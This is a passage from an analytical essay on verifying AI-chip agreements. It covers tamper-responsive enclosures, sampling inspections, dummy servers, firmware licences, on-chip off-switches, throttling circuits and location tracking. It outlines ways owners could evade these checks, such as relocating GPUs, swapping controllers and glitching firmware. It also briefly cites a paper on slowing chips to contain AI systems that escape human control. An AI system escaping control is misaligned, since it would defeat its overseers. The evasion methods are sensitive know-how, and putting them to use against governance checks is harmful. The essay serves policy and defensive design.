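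A tamper-responsive enclosure disables the accelerators when it detects a breach. Its walls might contain a conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it. On existing hardware, a bank of capacitors could then send a destructive voltage into the chips. Petrie and Aarne also describe one-time switches spread throughout a chip, but only the chip's designer could add them. A battery would keep the sensors working after the owner disconnected the power.

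An intermediate design derives a secret key from the physical properties of the casing. Breaking the casing destroys the key, and without it the accelerator can no longer sign reports or decrypt its firmware. But one leaked copy of the decrypted firmware could get every disabled accelerator of that type running again.

Only the responsive design stops a state that has openly left the agreement, but its self-destruct mechanism could go off by accident. If false alarms destroyed an assumed 0.1% of the compute trays each year at a site with 25,000 trays and $5 billion of hardware, the owner would lose 25 trays a year, worth about $5 million, and could insure against that loss. A hacker who could trigger every enclosure at once would be a much greater danger, but the sensors can work without a network connection, so the designers can leave out any remote trigger.

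A more serious objection is that a state may be able to defeat the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne know of four devices for protecting cryptographic keys that hold the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. Nobody outside government seems to know what an attack would cost per device, or whether it would work reliably on thousands of servers. An enclosure that costs a state a few hundred thousand dollars to open would still protect a single server well, so the cost of repeating the attack matters more than whether it is possible.

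#### Repairs

Sealing a server conflicts with the way technicians repair it. Norton and Ober's HGX specification lets a technician replace one faulty GPU and keep the other seven, but in a sealed server each such repair would require opening the enclosure.

How often this happens depends on the failure rate. The rate was under 1% a year for the GPUs in Cao and colleagues' V100 cluster, but the repair intervals that Reuters reported correspond to at least 20% a year.

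| GPUs in one enclosure | Expected GPU faults a year at 1% | Expected GPU faults a year at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 4 (NVL72 compute tray) | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 8 (HGX server) | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| 72 (NVL72 rack) | 0.7 | 14 |

At the lower rate, most HGX servers would never need to be opened because of a GPU failure. At the higher rate, a typical server would need opening more than once a year. Fans, drives and power supplies also fail, so designers should put as many of these parts as possible outside the sealed boundary.

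Petrie and Aarne propose including spare accelerators so that the enclosure can stay closed after a few failures. This works better in an NVL72 rack, where every GPU connects through the switches, than in Google's TPU grid, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between others. If the owner needed only 64 of the 72 GPUs, the eight spares would last more than ten years at the lower failure rate but less than seven months at the higher one. An eight-GPU server has no spares unless the owner accepts running with seven.

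The alternative is to open enclosures only in front of an inspector. A site with 10,000 GPUs would have about two GPU repairs a week at the lower rate and five or six a day at the higher one. Resident inspectors could manage either, though at the higher rate repairs would take up much of their time. The owner could also keep a few sealed servers in reserve and save the broken ones for a weekly visit. This would be a nuisance, but AI companies have a good reason to accept it if other countries wouldn't otherwise trust them to run the hardware at all.

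Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers might accept an extra cost of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level political support. For a $300,000 server, those amounts are $3,000 to $6,000, $15,000 and $60,000. A seal and camera system seems realistic within the first budget, but a self-destructing casing that can cool eight GPUs might need one of the larger ones.

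### Counting and inspecting the hardware

Inspections can begin without new chips or enclosures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, proposes tracking the chain of custody of AI chips. Inspectors would check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture until destruction. The checks are meant to ensure that nobody has assembled a large undeclared cluster, so owners of a few chips could be exempt. Hard-to-copy identity marks would help inspectors recognise each chip, and cameras could watch it between visits.

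Chips sold before the scheme began are harder to track, because nobody has kept a complete record of them. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could establish after the fact where many of these chips are and who owns them. To detect relocation, the custody record would also need to include which server each accelerator belongs in, because an accelerator moved to an unmanaged host in the next room still has the same owner and address.

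Baker and colleagues also propose tamper-proof, compliance-locked servers, which would not run any workload that breaks the rules. The lock would make a hidden server useless for prohibited work even if custody checks, which are meant to find missing hardware, had failed. Custody checks could likewise compensate if the lock failed. A hidden server could still do permitted work, so they suggest requiring licences that stop undeclared servers from running. Nobody has yet built a compliance-locked server or tested one against serious attackers.

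#### How many servers to check

Suppose an owner has emptied a share p of the servers at a site. One random check misses the removal with probability 1 − p. After n independent checks, the inspectors find at least one empty server with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 5%, the chance that 59 checks all miss is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

| Share of servers emptied | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
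|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of accelerators missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. On a small site, inspectors need slightly fewer checks than the formula gives, because they never check the same server twice. But a regulator usually cares about a fixed number of accelerators, which is a smaller share of a larger stock. If 1,000 GPUs on 125 HGX boards are missing from a site with 100,000 GPUs, p is 1% and 299 checks are enough. If they could be missing from anywhere in a country with a million GPUs, p is 0.1% and the inspectors need about 3,000 checks.

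Inspectors can spread the work over several visits. If 1% of the servers are empty, a visit with 59 checks has only a 45% chance of finding one, but five such visits raise the chance to 95%. This works against an owner who wants to keep the accelerators elsewhere for years, but badly against one who needs them for two months.

The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose the sample, that the owner can't refill an empty server before they reach it, and that they can tell a working accelerator from a fake.

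#### Dummy servers

An American prosecution shows why the last assumption matters. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of Supermicro, with conspiring to send AI servers to China illegally. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. The defendants allegedly had many of them repackaged in unmarked boxes and shipped to China.

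They then allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working physical copies. The manufacturer audited one warehouse in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. It isn't clear from the announcement whether the dummies fooled anyone, and the defendants can contest the allegations in court. Fortune (2026) identified the manufacturer as Supermicro, which prosecutors didn't charge.

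Checking more servers does not help if inspectors accept every dummy, which may be the case if they only read serial numbers. If a fraction p of servers contain dummies and inspectors recognise a dummy with probability d, the chance of finding at least one in n checks is 1 − (1 − dp)ⁿ. At p = 5%, inspectors who recognise half the dummies need 119 checks for a 95% chance of finding one, compared with 59 if they recognise them all.

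An inspector could check that a server still contains its accelerators by giving it a fresh problem that only eight working accelerators could solve in the time allowed. The inspector would first have to unplug the server's outside network connections, because a dummy could otherwise forward the problem to the real accelerators elsewhere. Owners will object that the tests interrupt their work. At a site with 12,500 servers, 299 tests would affect about 2% of the machines, though a large training job may have to stop if any of its servers do. Inspectors could reduce the disruption by testing each server when its current job reached a natural break, as long as cameras or seals stopped the owner from putting accelerators back before the test.

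If the owner replaces the governing BMC and puts it back before an inspection, a computing test won't reveal the swap. To detect it, inspectors need seals on the server or a record of the controller's readings that they can compare with the site's power use.

#### Broken accelerators and talkative staff

Owners can try to explain missing accelerators by claiming they were removed for repair. Chain-of-custody rules could counter this by requiring owners to keep every dead accelerator until an inspector has seen it. Suppose that 20,000 of a site's 100,000 GPUs fail in a year, and the owner relocates another 1,000 and reports them as broken. About 4.8% of the reported failures are then false, and inspectors who ask to see 59 of the reported GPUs at random have a 94% chance of choosing at least one that the owner can't produce. If only 1% of the GPUs failed in a year, the extra 1,000 would double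 the number of reported failures, which should attract attention without any sampling.

Baker and colleagues also recommend confidential whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. These work best against large removals, since any of the hundred or so technicians needed to move 50,000 GPUs in a month might reveal it. Replacing the BMC modules for a thousand GPUs in NVL72 racks would need far fewer people, and a government could choose them for their loyalty.

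### Locks inside the accelerator

The escape relies on accelerators working in any host without authorisation. A check inside the accelerator would prevent this. Ansari describes enforcement built into hardware as still largely theoretical, but designs for it now exist in firmware and in silicon.

#### Licences in firmware

Petrie's early proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), uses a chip's existing firmware to keep the chip disabled unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. Existing chips could support this within about a year if they can verify firmware, refuse older versions and store data securely when the power is off. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three features.

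This is much faster than waiting for new chips, but Nvidia would have to write and sign the firmware, and the owner would have to install it. The regulator could have inspectors watch the installation and later check a sample of servers to make sure none had been missed.

The licence period determines how much computation an owner can do after relocating the accelerators. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 10,000 H100s with 90 days left on their licences could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. With two days left, they could perform about 7 × 10²³. Short licences are much safer, but they make honest owners more dependent on the regulator.

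An expired licence can slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a RAND version in which an unlicensed GPU runs at 1% of its normal performance, and compares it to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for paying customers.

An attacker with physical access may be able to defeat the firmware. Petrie and Aarne describe the usual method, in which the attacker loads altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature. A chip without protection against this can wrongly accept the altered firmware. The 2024 proposal says physical attacks are possible but might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

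#### Thousands of off-switches

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks through the chip to remove this single point of failure. Each block would control a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing.

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero, and its part of the chip doesn't work.
2. The block generates a new random number, which the owner passes to the authority that issues licences.
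3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops its part of the chip when none is left.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. The blocks store only the public key for checking signatures, so reading the chip's contents wouldn't let anyone forge a licence. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

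The zero allowance at power-on is particularly useful against relocation. An owner normally has to disconnect an accelerator to move it, which would erase any remaining allowance. The accelerator could not compute in its new host until the authority issued another licence.

The authority might issue a licence for a relocated accelerator without knowing that it had moved. A licence request proves which chip it came from, but not where that chip is. Even if the authority accepted requests only through governing controllers, the owner could leave the controller in the old server and relay requests to it from the relocated accelerator. Seals or random inspections would still have to establish that the two were together. If an owner openly leaves the agreement, the licence lock doesn't depend on these checks, because the authority can refuse all further licences.

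Such an authority could switch off a country's data centres, and few governments would give a rival that power. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to approve each licence. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which a country licenses its own chips, using a small set of approved machines, while a rival monitors how many licences it issues. The rival couldn't stop anything, but it would notice if 12,000 accelerators requested licences in a country whose governed servers contained 10,000.

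The off-switch is still only a proposal. Because it needs new chips, it faces the same delay of roughly four to eight years as any other check built into new accelerators.

#### Slowing the chip down

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits that slow AI work without shutting the chip down. The paper is mainly concerned with AI systems that escape human control, but the same circuits could slow an accelerator whose licence has expired.

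In a simulation of Nvidia's A100, reducing the usable part of a large shared cache to an eighth made the GPU process prompts 80% more slowly, but it still generated answers at almost its normal speed. Making the same cache respond eight times more slowly had nearly the opposite effect, cutting the speed of generating answers by 80%. A regulator could therefore restrict one kind of work more than another. The circuits that impose these limits are tiny, and the GPU settles at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond.

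An 80% cut would be a weak penalty for relocation, because an owner could make up for it with five times as many accelerators. In the earlier HGX example, it would raise the cost per unit of useful computing from $37,780 to about $189,000. A fallback to 1% of normal performance would raise it to almost $3.8 million. Combining several of the circuits slows the chip further, and a mistake by the regulator does less damage with even a partial slowdown than with an off-switch. Ma and Forzani simulated only inference, so the effect on training is unknown. They also leave the decision about when to slow the chip to another trusted mechanism, which for relocation would have to be a licence check like the one Petrie proposes.

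#### Whether the chips are secure enough

Baker and colleagues doubt that any lock inside current or next-generation AI chips would withstand a determined attacker. Security features in high-performance chips have a mixed record. In one of their examples, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable security features.

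They also expect the problem to persist. Chip makers compete on speed and release dates, and security can make chips slower and delay their release. Customers hold the chips and can attack them in private. A flaw in the silicon is usually permanent, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Locks may still be useful despite this record. iPhones were once easy to unlock and are now much harder, according to research that Baker and colleagues cite. Breaking one chip in a laboratory also doesn't show how to unlock 10,000 and keep them running, and Petrie's thousands of blocks are designed to make unlocking at that scale expensive. But a software attack that works on one chip may work on all of them with almost no extra work, so relying on a firmware licence is riskier than relying on a lock that an attacker must physically defeat on every chip.

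Baker and colleagues prefer to monitor current accelerators with separate devices, which designers can optimise for security and add to existing machines. However, a separate controller is easier to leave behind when an accelerator is moved. A check built into the accelerator always moves with it but may be easier to break. Combining a separate controller with a seal and a firmware licence would avoid relying entirely on any one of them, because the owner of a relocated accelerator would have to get past the seal and also renew or defeat the licence.

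### Location checks

Of these remedies, location software is the closest to wide use, mainly because the United States wants to stop chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check whether advanced AI chips sent abroad have been diverted to countries such as China. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had cleared the Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The Act was therefore likely to become law, but Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

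In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, has since said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia had put nothing in writing and didn't comment.

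The bill leaves the method open, and options include inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, and signals that reveal a chip's location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that this version requires "periodic" audits but not random ones. An owner who knows the date can return the accelerators before the auditors arrive. Periodic audits don't have to be predictable, so the Commerce Department could fix this by choosing random dates.

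#### Nvidia's software

Nvidia first offered its Fleet Intelligence software as an optional service that customers install themselves. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would require the software at neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software apparently remains optional for other customers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia has given no date for the new requirement.

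A program on the server collects readings from the GPUs and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the program is read-only and, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, can confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. The software estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

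The time a chip takes to reply to a question shows the farthest away it could be, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the question was sent, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away by cable. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. The method only works if the chip itself signs the reply, because otherwise a computer near the questioner could answer for it.

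The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, puts the accuracy of location estimates at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not a governed server from an unmanaged host in the same building.

#### When an accelerator stops reporting

Fleet Intelligence should show when a GPU goes missing, because it keeps an inventory and a GPU moved out of its server leaves the reporting program behind. It is unclear whether anyone would act on this. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia plans physical inspections after delivery but hasn't disclosed its enforcement procedures or any penalties. According to Wccftech, Nvidia has also confirmed that the software contains no kill switch, so it doesn't disable GPUs.

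Whether the Chip Security Act would reveal a missing accelerator depends on the method the Commerce Department chooses. An audit would reveal it at the next visit, if the auditors could recognise a dummy. A company's own statement would reveal it only if the company were honest. If the method were location signals, the signals would stop, and chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that the accelerator had reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The rules would need to state whether a loss of signal is enough for suspicion.

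Even a strict rule about missing reports would leave a gap, because the Act concerns the country and user that a chip reaches, not the server it runs in. An owner could move an accelerator to an unmanaged host at the same approved site, install the reporting software there and pass every location check. To close this gap, the report would have to identify the governing controller as well as the accelerator, and inspectors would have to periodically confirm that the two were still in the same machine.
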